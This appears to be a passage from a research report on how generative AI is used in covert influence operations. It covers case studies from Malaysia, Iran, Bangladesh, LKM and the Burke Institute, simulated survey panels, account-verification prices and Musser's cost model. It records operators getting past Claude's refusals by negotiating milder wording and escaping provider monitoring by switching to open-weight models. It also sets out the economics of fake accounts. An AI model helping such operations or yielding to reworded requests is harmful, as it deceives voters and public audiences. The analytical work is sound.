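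Before generative AI, people did this work by hand or with fairly simple software. The Internet Research Agency's staff tracked American social media groups by size and activity. Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist now at Vanderbilt University, recalls in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* that a decade ago he sorted people into clusters using 10 or 20 variables, such as region, race, politics and income. He says this "was considered good enough".

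Governments could also buy audience research. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes a large Chinese industry that monitors public opinion for officials. A 2016 central directive boosted the industry by making government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to online controversies. Universities, hospitals and tax offices now buy its services. These firms know Chinese audiences well, but staff with good enough foreign language skills are scarce, and Ohlberg suggests that the firms' products may work less well abroad because of assumptions built into them for the domestic market.

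The best alternative to AI at this stage is therefore a data analyst working with somebody who knows the country.

### A platform for Malaysian elections

In 2026 Anthropic removed an account that had used Claude to build and run a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it as influence-as-a-service. The operator presented the platform as a tool for cyber intelligence and for countering disinformation, but advertised it in its own documentation as a "military-grade" system for political operations.

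The operators loaded census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records into the platform. They used Claude to help build a system that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, so that a campaign could exploit local tensions over race, religion and royalty.

The operators could also use the platform to act on this research. It managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which rewrote articles from real Malaysian outlets and republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source. The operators fabricated intelligence dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account but names no client. The operators sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but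 Anthropic found no evidence that they won it.

Claude refused some requests outright and others in part. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. Much of the audience research probably gave Claude little reason to refuse, because lawful political parties also study who lives in each constituency and how they vote.

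Anthropic put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale because its material appeared on several platforms but showed no sign of reaching authentic communities. The rating is weak evidence about the quality of the targeting, since the constituency profiles had little time to make a difference. The operators registered the Malaysia Pulse domain only in May 2026, and a linked YouTube channel had posted a single video.

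It is also unclear how much the profiles added to what a Malaysian political consultant could have offered. Anyone who follows the country's politics could have named race, religion and royalty as sensitive subjects. Claude's main contribution was to write the software and apply these themes 222 times. A foreign company would otherwise have needed programmers and local analysts for that work.

### Doctrine manuals for Iranian institutions

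Three Iranian accounts used Claude mainly to organise their work. Anthropic linked each of them to a state-aligned institution:

- The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization belongs to the culture ministry and has a network of cultural attachés.
- The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in the north-east, ran a "cognitive warfare command room" from a seminary in Mashhad.
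- The Bina Cultural Observatory is part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

The users described a "soft war", a non-military plan to shape public opinion in Iran and abroad. They had Claude write doctrine manuals setting out the ideology behind the work and how staff should carry it out. They also used it to design systems of personas, early-warning procedures and schedules for amplifying messages. Their target databases named international officials and Iranian opposition figures. For the culture ministry, they produced a nine-part portfolio of influence work abroad and plans for organising the Supreme Leader's funeral. They worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20.

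Some of this planning accompanied real campaigns. The leaders of the Mashhad command room ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh ("Catapult"), where dozens of activists repackaged public reports from Iran's security services under personas with no visible link to those services. Paid campaigns then spread the material across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the network also attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

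Anthropic estimates that producing the planning documents without AI would have required a fully staffed programme office. That may be right about the volume, but a ministry already employs officials who write plans, so AI mostly saves this kind of operator time and money. A long manual also doesn't show that anyone followed it, and neither does Anthropic's Category Three rating, which was based on the content's distribution by sympathetic channels on several platforms.

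Other operators in the same threat report planned without much help from AI. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic appears to have done most of the planning offline before making any requests. In Kenya, an operator who ordered tweets in batches of 50 had already chosen the core messages, and Anthropic concluded that Claude mainly gave the operation volume and the appearance of authenticity.

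Chinese operators have also asked Western AI tools for planning help. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), the uses that technology companies have reported include research on political topics, analysis of social media, and internal documents with detailed instructions for future operations.

### The GoLaxy files

GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was already selling a public-opinion monitoring system in 2009. In April 2025, Goldstein received a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be the company's internal documents, apparently leaked by an employee unhappy about pay and conditions. Goldstein and Benson published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*. They say it details how the firm harvests data, builds precise profiles and "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". The files support the claim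 about harvesting data much better than the claim about deploying propaganda.

The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) gives the fullest account of the files. The files describe a system that collects 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat, as well as four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. GoLaxy also claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American political and public figures. But the documents do not show what the firm does with its data on American politicians or how detailed it is, so a "profile" could be a psychological assessment or just a photograph with a list of public statements.

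According to the files, GoLaxy also identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts while countering opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, and pushed narratives that played down the dissent. In December 2023, shortly before Taiwan's election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. The documents don't establish that AI wrote these recommendations or that they changed any votes.

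GoLaxy denies doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and denies building a bot network. Former US officials told the Times that American intelligence had confirmed the firm's partnerships with Chinese security agencies. This makes it more likely that the firm had serious clients, but it isn't evidence that the technology worked.

GoLaxy makes its most ambitious claims about its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which it advertises as able to follow political events, target people in real time, create high-quality content and counterattack quickly. The Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically, or whether the technology could do all that the firm promised. According to Ohlberg, researchers found that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage of development, and fully autonomous systems still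 seem to be largely in testing.

The leak is better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build than of what recent models have added, because most of the documents are undated and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models several news reports connect with GoLaxy's personas, did not release its R1 reasoning model until 2025. The Times cites GoLaxy's website as the source for its statement that the firm's platform has begun using DeepSeek.

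A leak from Geedge Networks, another Chinese company, which sells technology for censoring and monitoring the internet, suggests that computing power is a practical limit on profiling. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, found that Geedge's researchers wanted language models to combine people's movements, browsing and social ties into behavioural profiles. In 2024 the researchers complained of a shortage of AI chips and turned to simpler databases. Geedge is a surveillance firm, but an influence operator who wanted a detailed profile of every voter would need similar computing power, far more than for a plan based on 222 constituencies.

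### Testing messages on simulated people

Planners also want to know how an audience will react before they publish anything. Lawful election campaigns use polls, focus groups and trial advertisements. A covert operator can do the same, but each survey costs money and increases the number of people who might notice the project. A cheaper substitute is to have a language model answer as if it were the people surveyed, which *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls silicon sampling.

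*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes how researchers set up one such panel. They invented 500 American adults, each with a gender, age band, region and level of education. For each person, they gave the model a description with these attributes, followed by the survey questions. The model either chose an answer or scored every possible answer from 0 to 100. The researchers matched the overall share of each attribute but assigned the attributes independently, so the panel could have the right shares of graduates and pensioners but the wrong share of pensioners who were graduates.

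To test a message, researchers compare simulated people who have seen it with simulated people who haven't:

predicted effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

Suppose the simulated residents of Eastmere, the fictional town with the water company, rate their support for the sale at 50 out of 100 on average. If those who read a particular leaflet average 54, the leaflet's predicted effect is 4 points.

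The best-known early test of this method used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

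The result is impressive, but a correlation mainly measures whether a model puts effects in the right order and proportion. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would still be 1. The 70 experiments also covered many different subjects. It is probably easier to predict which of two unrelated experiments had the larger effect than to predict which of two drafts of the same post will work better, because the real difference between drafts may be tiny.

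Later tests come closer to that decision, and their results are less favourable. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) reports that simulated readers overstate the effect of rewriting a headline. Models playing personas were worse at predicting how people react to posts than a simple statistical method that counts and weights words. An operator with records of how people responded to earlier posts may learn more from them than from a simulated crowd.

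Accuracy also depends on the subject. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a prediction system on 276 economics experiments that observed people in real settings. The system was right 78% of the time overall, but experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas could be much harder to predict. Influence operators often choose such subjects, as the Malaysian platform did with race and religion.

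Simulated respondents are also too much alike. *The Average Patient* (2026), a paper on simulated psychiatric patients, summarises earlier survey research which found that models' answers vary less than real people's, change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, and match groups better than individuals. The lack of variation is a serious weakness for an operator looking for a receptive minority. If a message moves one person in ten by 20 points and the rest not at all, the average effect is 2 points. A simulated panel in which everybody moves by 2 points gives the right average but cannot identify the people worth targeting.

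Training a model on real responses helps it predict how people will answer. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies the model had not seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the same model without this training. They released the data and models publicly, so an operator could use them. But experiments on one population may not predict how another will respond, and few places that operators target have a comparable archive.

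An operator would also need to check whether the simulation works for its target population. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ran a careful check of this kind in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. They built simulated respondents from participants in a 2025 local survey and registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before asking real people those questions in 2026, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The 2026 survey had 1,161 respondents, and paying for a survey of that kind would cancel much of the saving from simulation. Anthropic's accounts of the Malaysian and Iranian operations don't mention simulated panels.

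### Does better planning produce a more effective campaign?

AI clearly makes planning easier. It helps most when an operator wants to influence a foreign country and has neither analysts nor anyone who knows that country. It helps less when the operator is a ministry with its own planners, or can carry on after one model refuses, as the operator behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently did.

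A good plan could help a campaign persuade more people, either by reaching more real viewers in places where they already spend time or by increasing the effect on each viewer. The cases above do not demonstrate either gain. The Malaysian platform had the most elaborate audience research and reached Category Two, while the radio operation in the Central African Republic, planned mostly offline, reached Category Four. These ratings can't settle whether better planning helps, because the operators used very different channels and Anthropic stopped some of them early.

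The Chinese cases are also inconclusive. Hanhijärvi finds that most AI-assisted Chinese operations had very limited impact, but many of them used AI to produce content, so their results don't show whether AI helps with planning. Former officials and experts disagree about whether GoLaxy's work on Taiwan's 2024 election had any effect. The party that Beijing opposed kept power but emerged weaker, and many factors besides GoLaxy's work could explain both outcomes.

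A convincing test would give one operator two plans, one written with AI and one by experienced staff, and compare the responses when the same accounts carried them out. None of the cases offers that comparison. Operators can run a rougher test by publishing several messages and repeating whichever gets the best response. As AI makes messages easier to produce, it also makes this trial and error easier, which may reduce the value of careful planning. However, the method only works if real people can see the operator's accounts.

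## Setting up accounts, personas and fake news outlets

An operator opening an account on a large platform usually needs a phone number, and an account with no picture, old posts or followers looks suspicious. A fake newspaper also needs a web address, a server and journalists, and a fake think tank needs experts. AI can make some of these things on request, but the operator has to buy, steal or gradually build up the others.

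| What the operator needs | What AI can supply | What the operator must still buy, steal or grow |
|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts | Help with software that manages them | Phone numbers that can receive a code, or finished accounts |
| History and followers | Posts to fill the timeline | Age and real followers |
| Profile pictures | Everything | Nothing |
| Websites | Code, design and articles | Domain names and hosting |
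| Bylines | Names, portraits and biographies | A reputation, if readers are to recognise the name |
| Apparent institutions | Logos, reports and promotional posts | Well-known experts and people who can appear in public |

### What a verified account costs

Most platforms text a one-time code to a new user's phone to check that a person is registering. AI cannot replace the phone number, so this step costs an operator about the same with or without AI. Vendors sell the codes from "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers.

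*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, introduced a daily index of these prices, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. A script collects prices and stock levels from a handful of these, and the index weights each price by the number of verifications available. If one vendor has 900 codes at 10 cents and another has 100 at 50 cents, the weighted average is 14 cents, compared with a simple average of 30.

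University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025, in US dollars per verification:

| Country, across all platforms | Price | Platform, across all countries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.93 | WhatsApp | 1.02 |
| Australia | 3.24 | Telegram | 0.89 |
| United States | 0.26 | TikTok and LinkedIn | 0.11 |
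| United Kingdom | 0.10 | X and Instagram | 0.10 |
| Russia | 0.08 | Meta | 0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. WhatsApp and Telegram cost more than other platforms partly because a user's phone number shows which country it comes from. An operator can use a Facebook account registered in Russia to post about American elections, but a WhatsApp message from a Russian number would look odd to a Brazilian voter.

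In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were buying local phone numbers, which is plausible, but the price data don't show who the buyers were. The index may also miss the largest operators because, as Dek notes, states often rely on their own infrastructure.

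The listed price can understate the real cost, because many codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers. If a code costs 26 cents and the buyer also pays for codes that fail, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first provider and 29 cents from the second.

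Operators can also reduce the cost by using one phone number for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) models this with prices from an earlier study by Thomas and colleagues, who found that verification codes sold for $140 per thousand and SIM cards for $140 to $420 per thousand. A code verifies one account, so it costs 14 cents per account. A SIM card that verifies five accounts costs 2.8 to 8.4 cents per account. However, a platform that catches one of the five can find the others through the number they share. Thomas and colleagues found that 58% of abusive accounts were in clusters of five or more that shared a phone number.

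These sums are tiny compared with an operation's wages. Verifying the thousand X accounts on the Malaysian platform would have cost about $100 at 10 cents each, and under $5,000 even at the Japanese average price. The Jerusalem Post quotes Roozenbeek as saying, "The costs are absolutely trivial." Technology that made verification free would therefore save an operator very little.

The same market also helps operators access AI. COTSI lists OpenAI among the services that vendors sell verifications for, and the fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

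### Age, followers and survival

Operators can also buy finished accounts. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence compare prices every year, and *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) gives average 2025 prices of 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account, 1.3 for X, 8.6 for Facebook and 71.5 for the Russian network VKontakte. Some of these accounts cost less than the average verification code, probably because sellers buy codes in the cheapest countries and reuse phone numbers. Accounts that are ready to run advertisements cost more, especially on YouTube.

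Cheap accounts may not last long. The researchers bought likes, comments and other engagement for harmless test posts, and identified about 30,000 fake accounts that delivered it. Five weeks later the platforms had removed 50.4% of them on average, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. X had removed 82% and TikTok only 4%. At X's rate, an operator who wanted 100 accounts to survive for five weeks would have to buy about 560, which would cost roughly €7. These accounts were mass-produced spammers, so a persona that posts less often might survive longer.

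Operators lose more when a platform removes an account with followers and a history. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts listed for sale, with median asking prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. About 30% dated from before 2020, and according to the study, their age helps them evade detection. Buyers may pay less, but $298 is about 3,000 times the average cost of verifying a new Instagram account.

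Operators can instead let new accounts mature. The Malaysian platform used software, built with Claude's help, that made each account behave like a real user for a while before the operators deployed it. The software does work that would otherwise require staff to tend a thousand accounts by hand, but it cannot change when an account was created.

Operators may also stockpile accounts for later use. Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts in the work of S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial surveillance vendor. A user had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas that supported or opposed the Iranian government. Anthropic believes the accounts were meant for later use, but did not conclude that anyone had used them in an operation.

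### Faces and bylines

AI has taken over profile pictures more completely than anything else an operator needs at this stage. Operators used to steal photographs of real people, as Russian military intelligence did in 2016, and investigators could sometimes find the original through an image search. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, traces the shift to faces made by generative adversarial networks. In these systems, one neural network produces images and a second compares them with real ones, until the first produces an image that passes as real. From 2019, the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist showed visitors a new generated face each time they refreshed the page.

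Operators used these faces widely on fake accounts, but couldn't choose what the person looked like. The pictures often had uneven glasses, strange earrings or meaningless backgrounds, and researchers learned to recognise them. Diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture that fits a written description, removed many of these flaws and let operators choose the clothes and the setting.

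Investigators found that portraits that look convincing on their own can look suspicious side by side. Before the 2023 climate summit in the United Arab Emirates, fake accounts promoting the summit's president used very similar portraits of women in front of landmarks, which suggested that the portraits came from the same prompt. In a campaign by the Israeli marketing firm STOIC, several accounts used slightly different pictures of the same invented men. DFRLab thought the firm had probably used Midjourney, an image generator that produces four pictures at a time, so an investigator who found three lookalikes had reason to search for a fourth. The operators of fake Moldovan accounts on Facebook carelessly left the watermark of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, in the corners of their portraits.

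The main advantage of an AI-generated photograph over a stolen one is that there is no original for anyone to find. It saves the operator little money, since stolen photographs were also free.

A language model makes it easy to invent a journalist or scholar, because it can supply a name and a biography along with the articles. But an invented expert has no real past, which a suspicious editor can discover by checking. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) mentions articles on African politics credited to a "Dr. Manuel Godsin", of whom investigators could find no credible trace.

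### The LKM network

A fake news site needs a domain name, hosting and software, and AI coding tools help with the software. Anthropic found that the operators of the Malaysian platform used Claude Code to build dashboards for managing fake accounts and tracking likes and views. Templates already made basic news sites easy to set up, so coding help probably adds more to custom tools like these dashboards than to the sites.

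LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake news sites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the sites' material. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for audiences on six continents. Their main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

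The outlets supported different political sides in different places, which is why Anthropic considers the network an influence-as-a-service operation. The 318 articles about the DRC typically supported its government, particularly over mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict, but could not identify them and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

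The network used Claude mainly to write original articles and to rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant. It put invented reporters' names on the articles, and many of the commenting accounts had AI-generated portraits. AI therefore supplied much of what visitors to the sites would see. The agency still had to register the domains, arrange hosting and obtain more than 300 X accounts. At the average price of an X verification, those accounts would have cost about $32.

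Investigators exposed the network through its shared hosting. All the seemingly separate newsrooms ran behind a single installation on a hosting service, and its identifier led to one operator's account. Other evidence was consistent with a coordinated network. The operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the fake X accounts dated from that June and July. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes, with the tone adjusted for each region.

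Hosting each site separately would have hidden the connection better, but the operators would have had to manage 70 sets of bills and passwords. AI can easily vary the wording and design of 70 newspapers, so a shared server or registration date may now be better evidence of a connection than a shared style. The larger Russian network CopyCop runs over 300 fake news sites using AI models on its own machines, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025).

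LKM's 70 outlets did not give it an audience. Anthropic put the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale because its material appeared on its own sites and X accounts but showed no sign of spreading further. Some of the followers were fake personas, and in the first few weeks the vast majority of these had ties to the DRC. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, though the sites had already been running for some months.

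### The International Burke Institute

A think tank is harder to fake than a local newspaper, because readers expect to recognise some of its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute called itself an "expert community", gave a street address in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia over Western countries. Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026) reports that Meta also regards the institute as part of a Russian influence operation.

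The operators made the institute look scholarly mainly by plagiarizing. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The website credited some of them to the wrong people. It attributed a Bradford professor's article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor to a professor at Nottingham, and a Migration Policy Institute paper to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. The operators may have confused Howell with Kate Hooper, one of the paper's real authors.

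The institute rejects the accusations. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it argued that others' use of its name or publications does not prove cooperation. The Jerusalem Post quotes the institute as saying that it publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". The misattributed articles contradict the claim of full attribution.

ChatGPT played a much smaller part. The operators used it mainly to write social media posts and comments promoting the institute's articles, and told it to remove signs that they were Russian. They also had it make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and write German posts for one of them. OpenAI's models did not write the articles or the country reports on the website. Some of the articles appear to be machine translations of a Slavic speaker's drafts. One calls Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the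 "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

OpenAI can rule out only its own models, so another company's AI may have helped with the reports. But the operators didn't need AI for most of the articles in the sample. Copying a paper takes minutes and provides real research by a real scholar, which is hard to match with generated text. By contrast, 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that AI wrote the essays published by the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which an American advertising firm runs with Israeli funding. The institute published more than 100 of them in under a month.

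Setting up the Burke Institute also took time and may have required real people. The domain dates from February 2025, but Fortune checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October 2025. OpenAI found signs that a handful of people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, though it could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

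The operation reached only a modest audience. The institute's accounts had few subscribers and its posts typically got few views, while the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

Other operators have borrowed the identity of a whole organisation. Anthropic linked one operation to UAE government officials who wanted to discredit the Muslim Brotherhood. Its user created a front group that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation, and published state-written human rights reports in its name. A borrowed name brings a reputation that AI cannot generate, but its real owner may object. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Burke Institute listed at least three of the think tank's current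 and former experts, none of whom had ever heard of the institute.

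## Writing, translating and illustrating the material

Generative AI can produce the steady supply of articles, posts, pictures and videos that fake newsrooms and personas need. Researchers have measured its contribution to this stage better than its contribution to planning or setting up accounts. Their results suggest that it saves a lot of labour and that its text persuades readers about as well as the propaganda it replaced.

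### From source story to finished item

Operators often start by copying real news, because it is almost free and makes a fake outlet look busy. AI can do the job of picking the stories. DC Weekly, a site with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet, used a model to score articles from other publications. One Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75, according to a stray note in the published text. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, who quote the note in *Generative propaganda* (2025), presume that the operators favoured the highest-scoring articles.

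The operator then gives the story a slant, which used to take a writer who knew the audience's politics. Other stray notes show that DC Weekly's operators asked for a cynical tone about the American government and NATO. Anthropic found that LKM, the French agency behind about 70 fake newsrooms, had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences and add political angles to stories that had none. LKM specified each article's format and length, so software could publish the results directly. A model can also work from much less than a full article. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 wrote propaganda-style articles from a short statement of the main claim.

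AI replaces both the translator and the local speaker who would have corrected the idioms. A contractor with links to Russia used Claude to turn Telegram posts into Latin American Spanish for the state outlet Sputnik. Falsos Amigos, a network very likely based in China, ran 11 websites that republished articles from Chinese state television in languages including English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that the network almost certainly used AI to summarize and translate them. Clumsy phrasing has often exposed foreign operators, so better translation may help them stay hidden.

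An operator who wants a claim to look popular needs many versions of it. The old method was "copypasta", in which many accounts post the same text, so searching for one sentence can turn up all the copies. Some operators used software that swapped words according to fixed rules. A language model can reword every copy while keeping the meaning, which Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in a working paper also called *Generative Propaganda*, call "AIPasta". Operators repeat claims partly for the psychological effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* cites the "illusory truth effect", people's tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it several times. But rewording doesn't remove every pattern, and *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) points out that the consistency of machine-written personas can help investigators detect them.

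Image generators replace illustrators and stock photographs. During the 2024 protests in Kenya, an influence operation posted AI-generated pictures of young protesters carrying Russian flags. DFRLab thought the operators hadn't meant them to pass as photographs. A 2023 picture of an explosion near the Pentagon was more deceptive, and the Russian state outlet RT shared it from its verified account. Anyone who looked closely at the picture could tell from the irregular fence posts and windows that it was fake.

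AI can replace a video's narrator and presenter and do much of the editing. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had produced more than 4,500 video essays by 2023. Each combined an AI voiceover with stock pictures and footage.

People still do much of the final editing, at least in the more careful operations. In one influence operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, staff sent material through correctors, managers and an approval committee. Other operators evidently read very little before publishing. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, left instructions to its AI model in articles and headlines, and some of Falsos Amigos' pictures still carried the Chinese broadcaster's logo. AI can also do some of the editing. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to turn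 newswire reports and government statements into screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

### Musser's cost model

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimates how much operators could save on short social media posts. The model compares two ways of working. In the first, a person writes every post. In the second, a language model drafts the posts, and a person accepts or rejects each one, perhaps after a light edit. The comparison depends on five quantities:

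- w is the worker's hourly wage. Musser uses $1.41 to $9.53, based on job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and a similar Russian group.
- L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, from 5 to 25.
- α is how many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post. Musser uses 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers working with AI.
- p is the share of drafts that the operator can use.
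- IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, from $0.0006 to $0.024.

The two costs are then:

human cost per post = w / L

AI-assisted cost per usable post = (w / (αL) + IC) / p

AI saves money when generating and reviewing drafts costs less per usable post than writing posts by hand. Running the model costs very little compared with labour, so this is roughly the condition α > 1/p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable and α is how many times faster it is to review a draft than to write a post. If only one draft in four is usable, reviewing a draft must be more than four times as fast as writing a post.

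In an example with round numbers near the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 40 cents. The same worker can review 75 model-written drafts an hour. Each draft costs 8 cents to review and 1 cent to generate, for a total of 9 cents. The cost of a usable post then depends on how many drafts the worker rejects.

| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable post | Compared with 40 cents for a human writer |
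|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 cents | 5 cents dearer |
| 22.5% | 40 cents | Break-even |
| 50% | 18 cents | 55% cheaper |
| 75% | 12 cents | 70% cheaper |
| 100% | 9 cents | About 78% cheaper |

If 75% of drafts are usable, a campaign of 10 million posts costs $1.2 million instead of $4 million. An operator who still spent $4 million could publish about 3.3 times as many posts.

Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, AI saved money once about 25% of drafts were usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. With 75% usable, a campaign of 10 million posts saved about $3 million, roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing it. The interval for that saving was wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because nobody knows precisely how much propaganda workers earn or produce. A campaign of that size is realistic, since Musser estimates from Twitter's data releases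 that operators linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each posted at least 15 million tweets.

Newer models should produce more usable drafts, but in the worked example, going from 75% usable to 100% saves only another 3 cents a post. Even if the model cost nothing to run, a post at 75% would still cost almost 11 cents, nearly all of it to pay the person who checks the drafts. An operator who trusts the model enough to stop checking pays only about 1 cent a post, so the main economic effect of better models may be to make publishing without review less risky.

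Refusals limit how much a model helps an operation, because a refused request produces nothing usable. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 2,200 malicious requests about British elections. Only three explicitly refused more than 10% of requests in any category, even though the requests used no tricks to get around refusals. The newest model dated from April 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current commercial systems. Claude, for example, refused some requests from the operators of the platform aimed at Malaysian elections.

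An operator can also switch to an open-weight model, which limits what a company gains by monitoring its users. Musser calculates that if human writing were the only alternative, a company would have to detect misuse in about 4% of outputs to make its model not worth using. If the operator could instead download a model that produced usable posts 70% of the time, compared with 75% for the monitored one, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign.

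The model's weakest point is probably its estimate of how much human writers produce per hour. Musser argues that this estimate already allows for shortcuts such as copypasta, but an operator who mostly copies other people's work does little writing that AI could replace. The model also leaves out the costs of accounts and distribution, which Musser notes may be higher than the cost of the content.

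### A one-person fake-news operation in Bangladesh

The fake-news operation in Bangladesh shows how far one person can automate this work. The operator, based in Gaibandha District, rotated through 29 Claude accounts and wrote a program that prompted Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, equal to 100 batches. Claude could not make the pictures, so the operator probably took the descriptions to another company's model. Further steps turned the material into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance.

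The stories were in Bengali and supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. They accused its opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator intended them for livestreams to rural supporters who could not read well. He or she wanted the language simple "so even village people understand". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this.

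AI helped here by letting one person do the work of a writer, a picture editor and a video team. Its language skills weren't needed, since a local operator could have written Bengali headlines without help. A writer who finished three such stories a day would have needed 100 days for the stories alone. Anthropic describes the process as running with minimal human oversight, so it was close to the cheapest case in Musser's model. An operator who invents the news also has less to check, because none of it has to be accurate.

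### DC Weekly before and after AI

Musser's figures are predictions, whereas Wack and colleagues could observe an operator changing its methods. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly as part of a Russian influence operation. The researchers had already downloaded a nearly complete record of the site's posts, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

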